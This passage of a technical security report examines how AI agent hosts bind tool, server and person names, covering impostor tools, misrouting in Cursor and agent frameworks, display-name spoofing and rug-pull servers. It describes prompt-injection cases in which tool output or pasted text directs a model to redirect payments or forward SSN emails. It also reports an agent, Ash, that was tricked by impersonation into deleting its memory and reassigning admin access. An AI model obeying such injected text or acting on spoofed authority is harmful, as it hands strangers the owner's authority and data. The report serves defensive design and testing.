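The drawback is that somebody has to decide which tools to leave out. If users do it, they need to look through each server's tools once, and the agent will sometimes lack a tool it needs. Many systems instead search a large catalogue for the tools whose descriptions best match the request. That saves work, but an impostor's copied description will match as well as the original, so the search might return only the copy. Blankenstein and colleagues' filter, for example, almost never kept an unsuitable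 tool, but when exactly two tools suited a request, it dropped 23% of the suitable ones. If it drops the accountants' tool and keeps the stranger's, no model can choose the right one.

A host can go further and give the model a single `send_invoice` tool, while the user's settings determine which provider it uses. The model then chooses the action but not the provider. This takes more programming, because the host has to translate the arguments into each provider's schema. It is worth the effort for a few sensitive jobs, such as payments and email.

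### Rewriting the descriptions

Providers write tool descriptions partly to get their tools called, so a host can replace them with its own plain descriptions. Wang tested a version of this on listings that praised a tool whose numerical limit was too low for the request. When the listings gave limits in separate fields and left out the sales text, GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool in 88% of trials, up from 49%. Telling the model to be careful was much less effective. A warning that some tools came from commercial partners clearly changed the choices of only one model in five.

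Rewriting tool descriptions well takes a lot of work. A person has to find out what each tool does, and check again whenever the provider changes it. If a model writes the new description from the old one, it may repeat the provider's claims in different words. The host may also introduce mistakes about arguments or limits that the provider had described correctly.

Plain descriptions make equivalent tools look more alike, so the model can end up choosing by list order. In Wang's tests, GPT-5.4-nano favoured the first tool by 72 points when the listings were identical, but not at all when only one tool covered the region or language in the request. A host that removes advertising should therefore also add the provider's prefix.

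### Asking the user

The last option is to let the user decide. Claude Sonnet 5 asked the user without being instructed to in the fully copied condition, and its error rate was only 6%. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 never asked in any of the 12 conditions, so a host can't rely on the model to ask.

Some of the questions were unnecessary. When the hostile tool had the right name and description but couldn't accept the task's arguments, only the honest tool could do the job. Claude still asked in 22% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 46%. With ten such hostile tools on the list, Claude asked every time. An attacker who can't divert any calls can still make the agent annoying to use, and a user tired of questions may start to accept whatever the agent suggests.

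The user also needs enough information to answer, and she doesn't have it if the model only asks which of two tools called `send_invoice` to use. The host should write the question itself and offer her own petnames for the providers as the choices, such as "our accountants" and "currency converter". The MCP specification recommends that hosts show users a tool's inputs before sending them, but the confirmation has to show the provider as well, because the customer and amount can be correct even when they are about to go to the wrong provider.

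People stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless, which weakens the simplest rule, asking for approval of every call. With an error rate of 4%, 96 of every 100 approvals would be routine. If the owner caught half of the errors, 2% of calls would still be misdirected, and the chance of at least one misdirected call in 100 would be 87%. The owner may catch fewer than half, since the bank customers in the SiteKey study rarely reacted to a missing picture.

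The owner would probably give better answers if the host asked less often. When she first connects a second server that can send invoices, the host can ask which provider should send them. One user in the Cursor forum thread *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures* similarly wrote the exact tool to use into the agent's standing rules. But the model may not follow a written rule every time, so the host should keep the owner's answer in its own settings. The host can then offer the model only the accountants' tool, and ask again if she connects another server that sends invoices.

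## Routing the call to the intended provider

Once the model has picked the accountants' tool, the host has to find the right connection for the call. The host can pick the wrong one even when the model chose correctly and every tool had a clear prefix.

### How Cursor called the wrong server

In October 2025, *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* reported that the code editor Cursor could send a tool call to the wrong server. The test used two servers that each offered a tool called `send_email`. Cursor added the server's name to each tool's name, so the model could choose between `mcp_email-mcp-server_send_email` and `mcp_mcp-tools_send_email`. In the published log, the model chose the second but the first server replied, because Cursor ignored the prefix when it made the call and used whichever `send_email` came first in its list. The study didn't find this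 fault in the other three hosts it covered, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop.

Cursor classified the report as a functional issue, but the stakes were high for some users, including one who ran commands with full administrator rights on several machines. In *CRITICAL BUG*, this user wrote that a November 2025 version always sent commands for the second machine to the first. Cursor later released a fix, but a staff member noted in *Cursor MCP client confused by multiple tenants of same system* that everyone who had confirmed the fix was using local servers, not remote ones. *Cursor still calls the wrong MCP tools* reports the fault again in a version from January 2026. The chat window showed the right server while the command ran on the wrong one. Staff replied that version 2.4 should fix it. Current versions may well be safe, but an auditor can't rely on the host's display to find out where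 a call went.

### Kumar's seven agent frameworks

Kumar looked for similar faults in software that connects agents through A2A, and found them in seven open-source projects from six organisations. The tests, from September 2026, used two harmless stand-ins for remote agents, one for a trusted agent and one for an attacker's agent with the same name. Kumar then had the software send a request to that name and recorded which connection it used. In six projects, the software used the connection to the attacker's agent.

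| Project | What the agent's name became | Which duplicate won |
|---|---|---|
| Google Agent Development Kit, Python | Name of a local agent | The first |
| Google Agent Development Kit, TypeScript | Name of a local agent | The first |
| BeeAI Framework | Name of a tool for handing over work | The first |
| UiPath LangChain | Name of a generated tool | The last |
| Mozilla Any-Agent | Name of a generated tool | The last |
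| AutoDev | Key in a table of connections | The last |
| Solace Agent Mesh | Address of a message queue | Neither, because both shared the address |

A new agent with the same name as a trusted one must come before it to receive its calls in the first three projects, but only has to come after it in the next three. Google's Python kit warned about the duplicate but still made the call. Any-Agent's result depended on OpenAI's Agents SDK, whose version 0.20.0 also warns by default and keeps the last tool. In 2025, Microsoft found that this SDK raised an error on duplicates. The two findings may concern different kinds of tools, but a programmer shouldn't assume that a library still rejects duplicates.

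Solace's agents communicate through a broker, a program that holds messages in queues until the recipients collect them. Solace derived the queue's address from the agent's name, so the two agents had the same address. Without running a full broker, Kumar confirmed that the software published requests to that address. Depending on the broker's settings, the attacker's agent might receive the message, wait as a standby or block delivery.

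Kumar planted dummy credentials that belonged only to the trusted agent, to test whether anything besides the request leaked, and saw none reach the attacker's agent. The reasons varied, and some had little to do with security. BeeAI dropped the agent's connection settings when it handed over work, and AutoDev had no setting for a separate credential per agent. Solace attaches the caller's whole configuration to each request, so if that includes tokens that let an agent act for the user, whoever collects the message gets them too.

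The attacker's agent never gained direct use of the trusted agent's tools either. In UiPath and BeeAI, however, its answer went back to a model with access to a tool on the host, so the answer could contain instructions to use that tool. A scripted model followed such instructions, which proves that the path exists but doesn't show how often a real model would follow them.

Kumar selected the seven projects partly because they had the fault, so they can't show how common it is. The attack also works only if the system has already admitted the attacker's agent. For Google's two kits, Kumar entered the duplicate names by hand. Google's software can also take names from Agent Cards in a registry, but Kumar didn't show that an attacker could get such a card into a real Google Cloud project. The results apply to particular versions, and the developers may have fixed the fault since then.

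The unsafe pattern probably spread through copied code. In at least six places, A2A's own samples stored connections under the name in the Agent Card. Kumar's search for the exact line of code returned 100 files, the maximum it collected, from 83 public repositories. Many were tutorials or copies of the same sample, so this isn't a count of vulnerable systems.

Seven other projects avoided the fault. Five reject duplicates: Microsoft's Semantic Kernel for .NET, Microsoft's Agent Framework for Python, Google's kits for Java and Go, and the Strands Agents SDK for TypeScript. The python-a2a library adds a suffix to later duplicates. Agno ignores the name in the Agent Card and routes by an identifier that the system's operator controls. This is the strongest of these designs because a remote agent can't influence the identifier.

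### Collisions that hosts create themselves

A host can also give two different tools the same name when it combines server and tool names. For example, if it joins them with an underscore, tool `b_c` on server `a` and tool `c` on server `a_b` both become `a_b_c`. Checking the original names for duplicates would not reveal the collision.

Splitting a combined name is just as unreliable, because a name with three underscores has three possible splits. bisma-nawaz describes a program that always split at the first underscore. It read the server in `mcp_my_server_my_tool` as `my` instead of `my_server`, which could affect permissions as well as routing. The proposed fix compares the name with a list of known servers and takes the longest match. That works for `my_server`, but if the user also has a server called `my` with a tool called `server_my_tool`, calls to that tool will go to `my_server`.

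Banning underscores from server labels prevents both the collisions and the wrong splits, because the first underscore then always marks the end of the label. A host can also keep the label and the tool name in separate fields. *MCP Tool Namespace Unification* (2026) describes this approach in OpenAI's Codex CLI, where the model's call contains the tool name `list_open_orders` and, separately, the namespace `crm`, so the host never has to split a combined name. Before version 0.121.0, Codex CLI registered tools in two ways that treated names differently, and some calls failed silently.

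Hosts also have to rewrite names because different systems accept different ones. MCP recommends a limit of 128 characters and allows dots. According to posts in *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, OpenAI's interface rejected a name of 66 characters and doesn't accept dots. Several kinds of rewriting can produce duplicates:

- Replacing dots with underscores turns `invoice.send` into `invoice_send`, which another tool may already use.
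- Converting names to lower case merges `getUser` and `getuser`, although Model Context Protocol advises hosts to treat names as case-sensitive.
- Shortening can remove the part that differs. The documentation for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, explains that it replaces the middle of any name longer than 63 characters with three dots. Zuplo's *gemini cli* warns users to watch for names that collide after this step.

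ToolUniverse keeps a table that links each shortened name to the original, and adds a number if two shortened names are the same. This keeps both tools available, but if the numbers depend on the order of registration, the name ending in `_2` could refer to a different tool after a restart.

### A procedure for safe routing

A host can avoid all these faults by routing calls only through names that it has assigned itself, each to a single provider. The procedure below follows Kumar's recommendations and adds a few details.

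1. Enrol the origin. When the user connects a server or remote agent, the host records where it comes from, such as its web address and public key, or the location of a program on the user's computer. As *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* recommends, the host also records the origin of its own built-in tools, so that no server can replace them.
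2. Issue an internal identifier. The host generates a new random one for each connection, takes no part of it from the provider, and never reuses it.
3. Map one model-facing name to each tool. The host builds the name from the user's label for the server and stores it in a table with the internal identifier and the tool's original name.
4. Fail closed on duplicates. The host compares the final names, after all rewriting and shortening, and ignores differences in capital letters and separators. If two match, it offers neither tool until the user has changed a label.
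5. Check the origin. When the model returns a name, the host looks for an exact match in the current table and confirms that the connection still leads to the recorded origin.
6. Attach credentials. Only now does the host fetch the password or token stored for that internal identifier.
7. Send and log. The host sends the tool's original name over that connection, and records the internal identifier, the origin and the model-facing name.

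The fifth step needs the current table because a model can return a name from earlier in the conversation. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* found that all four hosts sometimes tried to call tools from servers that the user had removed. Those calls failed because the tools no longer existed, but if a new server had taken over the old label, a host might have sent the call to that server.

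After the first four steps, the business owner's table could look like this:

| Internal identifier | Recorded origin | Tool's original name | Name shown to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| `c-58e1` | `mcp.acme-accounting.com`, key `9c41…e07b` | `send_invoice` | `our-accountants__send_invoice` |
| `c-a907` | `fx-tools.example`, key `52fd…18aa` | `send_invoice` | `currency-converter__send_invoice` |

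She asks the agent to send an invoice, and the model returns `our-accountants__send_invoice`. The host finds `c-58e1`, checks the server's key, fetches the token for the accounting service and sends the firm a call for `send_invoice`. The currency converter also offers a tool originally named `send_invoice`, but the host doesn't use that name to choose the connection.

If the server at the firm's address has a different key, the host stops before it sends the token or the invoice. If the model writes only `send_invoice`, the host finds no exact match and refuses the call. The procedure doesn't catch the error if the model picks the converter's tool, or if the owner assigned "our accountants", her petname for the firm, to the wrong server.

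Refusing ambiguous calls can be inconvenient. Iyer asked ten models to call tools from several servers and counted 154 calls that a strict resolver would refuse. In 114 of them, the model used a tool name that more than one server offered. The error rate ranged from 27% to 60% across the models, and was 57% for Claude Opus 4.8. A strict resolver also refuses when either server would have handled the call correctly.

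Iyer's milder version picks a provider itself if all the candidates are equally trusted, which eliminated these unnecessary refusals in the test. This is fine for choosing between two weather services but isn't safe for invoices, because the owner may trust two accounting firms equally and have hired only one. For tools like invoicing, the host should show the model only complete, unique names and refuse calls that use any other name.

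### Keeping credentials with their issuer

A stolen credential can do more lasting damage than a misdirected invoice, because the thief may be able to reuse it. Many remote servers use OAuth, a standard in which the user logs in at an *authorization server* and the host receives a short-lived code. The host exchanges this code for a token, which it sends with its calls. If a host uses several authorization servers and loses track of which one issued a code, a malicious server may trick the host into sending it a code issued by an honest one.

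According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, the July 2026 revision requires a host to store the credentials that identify it to an authorization server under that server's identifier, and not to use them with any other server. Before the host exchanges a login code, it must also compare the issuer named in the response with the one it recorded. Both rules are absolute requirements, unlike the protocol's rules about tool names. But authorization servers are only advised to include their identifier in the response, so sometimes the host has nothing to compare.

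Sources disagree on whether Gemini CLI checks the issuer of a response. Its documentation describes how it rejects a response from the wrong issuer, but Zuplo found no such check in the source code. The two accounts may describe different versions. An auditor can test this by sending Gemini CLI a response with a false issuer.

Checking the issuer doesn't distinguish between two MCP servers that share an authorization server, so the host also has to tie each token to one server. OpenAI's Agents API can do this by storing credentials in a vault and supplying the credential that matches the server's web address. But a web address can get a new owner, so for a sensitive server the host should also check the stored key.

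### Testing the routing

An auditor can test routing without a model by having a script call each tool by name. Routing should give the same result every time, so a few dozen calls are enough, rather than the thousands needed to measure a model's error rate. In Kumar's acceptance test, the auditor connects two providers from different origins under the same name. The host passes if it clearly refuses the duplicate, or if each call reaches the intended provider whichever was connected first.

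The auditor has to try both orders, because a faulty host passes in one of them. Here the call is always meant for provider A:

| Order of connection | A host that takes the first match calls | A host that takes the last match calls |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A | B |
| B, then A | B | A |

A thorough test covers five kinds of names: identical names, names that differ only in capital letters, names that differ only in a dot or underscore, names too long for the host, and the pair that becomes `a_b_c`. Testing each kind in both orders, with each provider as the target, on both local and remote servers takes 40 calls. The test servers should keep their own record of the calls they receive, since Cursor's chat window showed the wrong destination. Each server should also have its own dummy credential, so the auditor notices if one arrives at the wrong server.

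### The confused deputy

A host can send a call to the right provider on behalf of the wrong party. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy called this problem the *confused deputy*. In his example, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. A user who had no right to change those records gave the compiler the billing file's name as the place to write its output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

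A host can make the same mistake. Suppose the currency converter returns an exchange rate along with an instruction to call `our-accountants__send_invoice` with a new bank account number. If the model makes the call, the host will find the real accountants, check their key and attach the owner's token. Each routing step is correct, but a stranger has used the owner's authority by writing a name.

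*Object capabilities* are designed to prevent this. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and gives its holder permission to use it. With capabilities, Hardy's user would have given the compiler an open file instead of a file name. The user couldn't open the billing file, so couldn't have passed it to the compiler. Similarly, when the owner selects an invoice and a customer, her host could create a capability to send that invoice to that customer once, through her accountants. The converter's instruction would come without that capability, so the host would refuse the call.

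Capabilities are harder to use with a language model, because the model works only with text. If a capability is a secret string in the model's context, a stranger's instructions may get the model to reveal it. The host's code should hold the capability and give the model a label for it. The host also has to limit what each capability allows, in case the model uses the label for a purpose the owner never intended.

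MCP makes a similar distinction for handles. The July 2026 revision removed sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls returns a handle, such as `bsk_a1b2c3` for a shopping basket, and the model repeats it in later calls. For servers that authenticate their callers, MCP's guidance states that "a handle is a name, not a capability", and advises checking the caller's permission on every call. A customer who learns the handle `draft_831` shouldn't be able to send another customer's draft invoice. A server without logins can't check who is calling, so anyone who has a handle can use it. The guidance therefore recommends that these servers make handles random and limit how long they last.

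These checks keep out other customers, but they don't stop the currency converter's trick, because that call arrives with the owner's own login.

### Who should repair the fault

Kumar divides the responsibility among protocols, host software and the people who deploy it. A2A lacks a stable identifier for agents, and Kumar wants it to define one tied to an agent's origin and to state that hosts shouldn't rely on names for routing. A contributor had already asked the A2A project for a persistent identifier in 2025. A common identifier would help hosts from different companies refer to the same agent, but an impostor could copy it, so hosts would still have to check the origin.

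Host developers can prevent these errors without a new protocol, as the seven safe projects show. Google's kits for Java and Go reject duplicates under the same protocol that its Python and TypeScript kits use. Stricter naming rules might not have helped Cursor, because it already added prefixes, as MCP advises, but ignored them when it made the call. Host developers are best placed to find such errors, so they should bear most of the responsibility. A2A's maintainers should also correct their sample code, since other programmers copy it.

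Companies that deploy agents usually can't fix the host's code, but they decide which agents may join. They can require publishers to authenticate and give each agent its own queue on a broker. A small business owner can't do much of this, but until her host passes the routing test, she can limit herself to connecting one server at a time, as Cursor's staff advised in 2025.

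## Identifying the people and agents behind a message

A host can route every call correctly and still serve a stranger whom the agent has mistaken for its user. Suppose a business owner and her staff share a chat with an agent, and a message under her name tells it to send Alex the June figures. The host must determine whether she wrote the message and which Alex it refers to. These are separate questions, since an impostor may name the recipient precisely and the real owner may be vague.

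### What a sender's name proves

The evidence about a sender varies greatly in how hard it is to fake:

| Evidence | Who controls it | What an impostor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | The account's holder, who can usually change it at any time | To type the same name |
| Account identifier, often a long number | The platform, which keeps it constant | Access to the account, or a host that doesn't check where messages come from |
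| Authenticated session | The service that checked the login | The user's password or unlocked device |
| A claim in the text, such as "I'm the owner" | Whoever wrote the text | To write it |

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an attack on Ash, an agent that worked on the chat service Discord for its owner, Chris. A researcher who wasn't the owner kept asking Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed the Discord user ID was still the same and refused again.

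The researcher, still under the name "Chris", then opened a new private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation. Ash accepted the researcher as its owner because of the display name and tone. It complied with a request to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and tool settings, and let the researcher reassign administrative access. The case report doesn't give the number of trials for either channel, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often. In another case from the same project, Bau Lab (2026) reports that someone posing as the owner got an agent to send a false emergency message to its whole contact list.

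In the shared channel, Ash could compare the new "Chris" with the person it had just refused, but in the private channel it had nothing to compare. *Agents of Chaos* suggests putting the owner's user ID and name in the agent's standing instructions. That would help, but the model would still be comparing the IDs itself, and this attacker persuaded Ash to rewrite its own instructions. A host can instead compare the IDs in ordinary code and keep the owner's ID where the agent can't edit it.

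Code can also check the wrong field when identifying a sender. OpenClaw is an open-source agent framework that takes instructions from Telegram, Slack and other messaging services, and its operators list the people who may use the agent. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 13 security advisories in which the software checked that list against a name that senders could change. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, for example, if an operator allowed the account ID `alice`, anyone who changed their display name to "alice" also got in. GitHub Advisory Database's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

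OpenClaw's developers had deliberately accepted names as a convenience. One of their tests checked that a Telegram user could get in by username, and the fix reversed that test's expected result. They also wrote a tool that looks up each username on an existing list and replaces it with the numeric ID. An operator should check the results, because the tool finds whoever holds the username on the day it runs.

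*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* attributes the repetition to developers writing the code for each messaging service separately. One shared function that accepted only permanent identifiers would have prevented all 13 flaws. More such flaws have since become public. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) disclosed the same mistake for Slack in July, and NVD's *CVE-2026-53849* describes it for Discord.

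An account identifier is only as reliable as the connection that delivers it. In ten other OpenClaw advisories, the software accepted incoming requests without checking the messaging service's signature. An outsider who can send such a request can put any account identifier in it.

### What developers tell models about claimed identity

OpenAI ranks instructions by how they reach the model, not by who claims to have written them. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, every message has a role. OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of the developer who built the application, then the user's. Quoted text and tool output have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. The application sets each message's role, so a stranger can't gain authority by writing "I am the developer" in an email the agent reads. These rules are from the October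 2025 version. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no changes to the ranking.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models similarly bases how far Claude should trust someone mainly on their role in the conversation. Claude should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic.

Both sets of rules depend on the host to assign roles correctly, because the model sees only the assigned roles. They also don't separate the people in a group chat when the host gives everyone's messages the same "user" role, as it may. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction overrides an earlier one of the same rank. If the owner writes "don't send the figures to anyone" and a stranger in the chat then writes "send Alex the figures", the stranger's instruction takes precedence by ranking alone.

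The developer can prevent this by stating, in a higher-ranking message, whose instructions count. The host then has to label each message with its verified sender and remove any text in the message that imitates such a label. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests how models respond when users of different rank give conflicting orders or ask for data that only some of them may see. In real use, a model can't handle these cases correctly unless the host identifies who is speaking.

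A model may also know the rule but let someone talk it out of following it. For serious actions, such as deleting files or changing the owner, the host's own code should check that the request came from an account with permission.

Even a verified sender may not have written every word of a message. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes an article into a message from her own account and asks for a summary to email to her team. The article ends with an instruction to search her email for "SSN", the abbreviation for a US social security number, and forward the results to a stranger. OpenAI wants the model to write the summary and ask whether she intended that instruction.

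### How often agents pick the wrong person or record

A genuine instruction can still fit two people. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, tested what agents do in such cases. In one of their 16 tasks, the user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations fit equally well. The agent can't undo a cancellation, so it should ask which one she means. They varied what the agent's search returned and counted how often 36 models went ahead. They tested three newer models separately: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The percentages cover all 16 tasks:

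| What the search returned | 36 earlier models acted | Three newer models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first match and a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first match and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

When the search gave a count of two, the newer models always opened the second record and then never acted. When nothing indicated a second record, they acted about as often as they did when there was only one. Zhao and colleagues use a simple bound to show that a better model can't solve this. If everything the agent can look up is the same whether one record fits or two, the probability that it acts before asking must be the same in both cases. If the results differ slightly, the two probabilities can differ by at most the total-variation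 distance between the distributions of results, which is the largest difference in probability for any event the agent could observe.

A stricter instruction to the model can't supply the missing information either. Zhao and colleagues added a line that limited the agent to what the user's words authorised. When the search returned a count, the line cut the earlier models' rate from 54% to 9%. When the search returned only the first match, the line made the models about equally reluctant whether or not a second record existed. The note in the table has the same drawback for the newer models, which also held back when only one record matched.

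Users who sound certain can make models more likely to act when they shouldn't. When the user added "There is only one" and the search showed a count of two, the rate of acting rose from 65% to 78% among the 18 earlier models that reliably acted on a single record.

Zhao and colleagues also changed tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve the customers of a simulated shop. They added a customer with the same name and zip code as the one making the request, then ran 13 earlier models on 87 tasks. The benchmark's own lookup returns only the first match. When it returned the added customer, the agents changed the wrong account in 23% of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about one conversation in five.

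They then compared four lookups, with simulated customers who could give their street address. These figures are averages over both orders of the two accounts:

| What the lookup returns | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first match | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| Every match, with the street partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
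| Nothing until the customer gives a matching street | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

When only one customer had the name, the agents completed 66.0% of the tasks, so the street check did not lower the completion rate. Hiding part of the street address worked less well than it appears from the table, because the street name stayed visible. The agents often read out both partly hidden addresses so the customer could choose, which revealed the other customer's street name. The zeros in the last row follow from the design if the customer is honest. Anyone who knows the street can pass the check, so the shop still needs a login to verify who is asking.

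These rates don't show how often real shops make such mistakes, because the researchers created the namesakes. They also examined 418 lookup tools from MCP servers, other toolkits and benchmarks. Among the non-benchmark tools that limit their results, about two in five don't indicate when they leave records out. But nearly all of those return at least ten records, so if two people are called Alex, a search for that name would usually return both.

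*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) found a similar error rate in a different test, with 60 tasks, five models and six methods of using tools. The agents always picked the right tool, but with ordinary methods they acted on the wrong person or thing in about a quarter of runs. Two methods that checked the target before acting made no such mistakes, but each had only 300 runs, so the true rate could be as high as 1.3%. Zhao and colleagues note that such checks also leave more tasks unfinished.

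### Choosing between two contacts called Alex

Suppose the owner's contacts include Alex Chen, her sales manager, and Alex Moreau, who buys for one of her customers. She hasn't given either of them a petname. She types "send Alex the June figures", and the host's search returns both.

One way to decide is to compare the cost of a mistake with the cost of a question. If *p* is the probability that the host's best guess is right, guessing is cheaper when

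(1 − p) × cost of a wrong recipient < cost of asking

Suppose a question takes a minute of the owner's time, worth 50 cents. If Chen gets the figures by mistake, he deletes them, and the confusion costs about $5. If Moreau gets them, a customer learns the owner's profit margins, which might cost the owner $2,000 in the next negotiation.

| Best guess | Expected cost of guessing at 95% certainty | Certainty needed before guessing is cheaper |
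|---|---|---|
| Alex Chen, inside the company | $0.25 | 90% |
| Alex Moreau, outside it | $100 | 99.975% |

At the same 95% certainty, the host should send the figures to Chen but ask before sending them to Moreau.

The weakness of this method is *p*, because nobody has shown that an agent can tell 95% certainty from 99.975%. Zhao and colleagues propose a stricter rule that ignores the odds. An agent may act only if it has seen that exactly one record fits, if the user has settled the question, or if it tells her about the doubt while she can still undo the action. For Moreau, the two approaches almost always agree, and the strict rule is simpler to enforce. For Chen, the host may guess as long as the owner can recall the message.

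The host should tell the user when the agent has guessed whom a name refers to, because models often don't. When Zhao and colleagues made the actions reversible for 13 earlier models, 12 acted despite a count of two matches. Of those 12, 11 mentioned the uncertainty in no more than half of the runs in which they acted. The host can display a line such as "Sent to Alex Chen, sales", with an undo button, without relying on the model.

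Context can settle who a name refers to if it contains an identifier. If the owner is replying to an email from Moreau and types "tell Alex yes", the host can use the address on that email. A weaker clue, such as her conversation about sales this morning, only makes one Alex more likely.

Recency is an even weaker guide to which contact a name refers to. In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), an agent learns from its failures by writing rules for itself. After it tried to send an email to a name instead of an address, it wrote a rule that when several contacts match, it should pick the one with the exact name, the same city or the most recent contact, and ask the user if the choice is still ambiguous. But one of two contacts is nearly always more recent, so an agent with this rule would seldom ask. An outsider using the name Alex can also become the most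 recent match by sending a message, much as address poisoners put a false address in a victim's history. A host can safely use recency to list the more likely Alex first when it asks the user which one they mean.

When an agent asks which person a name refers to, the question has to distinguish the candidates. For example, it could ask "Alex Chen in sales, or Alex Moreau at Northfield, outside the company?" rather than "Do you mean Alex?", which fits both people. In the retail test, the two newest models made 14 changes to accounts after raising a doubt about the account. Ten of these followed an answer that couldn't distinguish the two customers, and none followed an answer that could.

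### Approvals that pass through other agents

Sometimes the person behind a request never speaks to the agent that carries it out. An owner might tell her assistant agent to pay a supplier, and the assistant might pass the job to a payment agent, saying "my user approved this". The payment agent's host can verify which agent sent the message, for instance through the sender's domain, but the message doesn't prove that the owner approved the payment. The assistant may have misunderstood her or followed an instruction hidden in a web page.

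Anthropic's constitution says that if an agent relays an approval it couldn't give itself, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved, and check consequential approvals against other information. OpenAI requires an assistant that delegates work to make sure that every agent below it keeps to the limits the user agreed to and stops when the user says so. The payment agent can't see whether the assistant did this.

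Honest agents can also change what the owner approved as they pass a request along. For example, she approves a payment to "Alex", but the next agent looks up the name in a different contact list and finds a different Alex. *AgentAsk* (2025) calls this *referential drift* and advises the receiving agent to ask someone, usually the sender, exactly whom the name refers to. This corrects an accidental mix-up, but a sender who is dishonest or has made the same mistake will confirm the wrong person. For a payment, the host should ask the owner instead.

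A *signed delegation record* gives the payment agent something better than the assistant's word. OpenAI already recommends recording the agreed limits in a structured form, with fields such as the allowed tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. If the owner's host signs a record like this, other parties can check it:

1. The owner's host shows her the payment, with the supplier's account number and the amount, and she approves it while logged in.
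2. The host writes a record with her identifier, the assistant's public key, the exact payment, an expiry time and a number that it never reuses. It signs the record with its private key.
3. The assistant sends the record with its request and signs the request with its own key, so that a thief who copies the record can't use it.
4. The payment agent's host checks both signatures and compares the request with the record. It refuses if the record has expired or if it has seen the number before.
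5. If the assistant passes the job on, it adds a signed record for the next agent. The final recipient checks every link and rejects any that allows more than the one before it.

The record contains an account number instead of the name "Alex", so it can't come to mean a different person in transit. A dishonest assistant also can't raise the amount, because the signature would no longer match.

The signature proves that the owner's host issued the approval, but the owner may have clicked "approve" without reading, or malware on her computer may have clicked for her. If she is an employee, the record doesn't prove that her company lets her spend that much. The payment agent must also get the host's public key from a source it trusts, or an impostor could sign a record in her name.

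If a broad record lets the assistant spend up to $500 with any supplier, text on a malicious web page can still lead the assistant to spend the money badly, and every signature will verify. Naming the exact payment prevents this, but the owner then has to approve more requests and may stop reading them.

The person who approved a payment may also withdraw her approval later. The signature on the record will still verify, so the payment agent's host has to check with her host that the approval is still in effect. If it can't check, the expiry time limits how long the old approval remains usable. An hour is long enough for one payment, but a week-long job would need a new approval or an online check along the way.

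## Noticing when a name comes to mean something else

An approval can also go out of date because the tool it covered has changed. Suppose the business owner checked her accountants' server carefully in January and named it "our accountants". By June the same petname may connect her to different software or even a different company, even though nobody has changed her host's table.

### How a correct binding goes stale

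This can happen in several ways:

- The provider edits a tool definition, for example by adding an argument to `send_invoice` that sends a copy to another address.
- The provider changes the code, or a library that the code uses, and leaves the definition as it was.
- The firm sells its software to another company, which gets the domain and the keys with it.
- A thief copies the provider's private key.
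- The provider replaces a key as a precaution. The server is still the right one, but its key no longer matches the host's record.

In a *rug pull*, a provider waits until users have approved a tool and then makes it harmful. *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a wallpaper tool that later searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads what it finds. The tool keeps its old version number so that the host has no reason to ask for approval again. *MCP-38* adds a slower variant, a series of changes that are each too small to raise an alarm. A host should therefore compare each new definition with the one the user approved, rather than with the previous version.

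Innocent changes are far more common. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the official MCP Registry as of August 2026. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51% had changed their description, packages or web addresses, and 370 had moved to a different hostname while keeping their registry name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the registry's records don't show whether a move was a migration or a takeover. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so a change to `send_invoice` wouldn't appear there.

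A few servers also account for most of the changes. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) tracked the registry for 89 days and found that three quarters of the servers' entries never changed, while the busiest 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes. New servers' entries changed most often, so a review is least reliable in a server's first weeks.

### An email tool that turned hostile

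In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that `postmark-mcp`, an npm package that let agents send email through the Postmark service, was stealing its users' messages. The developer had copied the code of Postmark's official server from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as expected, but a line added in version 1.0.16 sent a hidden copy of every email to an address on another site that apparently belonged to the developer. The public vulnerability database OSV lists the same version in *MAL-2025-47604* (2025). When Koi asked for an explanation, the developer deleted the package from npm without replying, but copies already installed kept working and forwarding email to that address.

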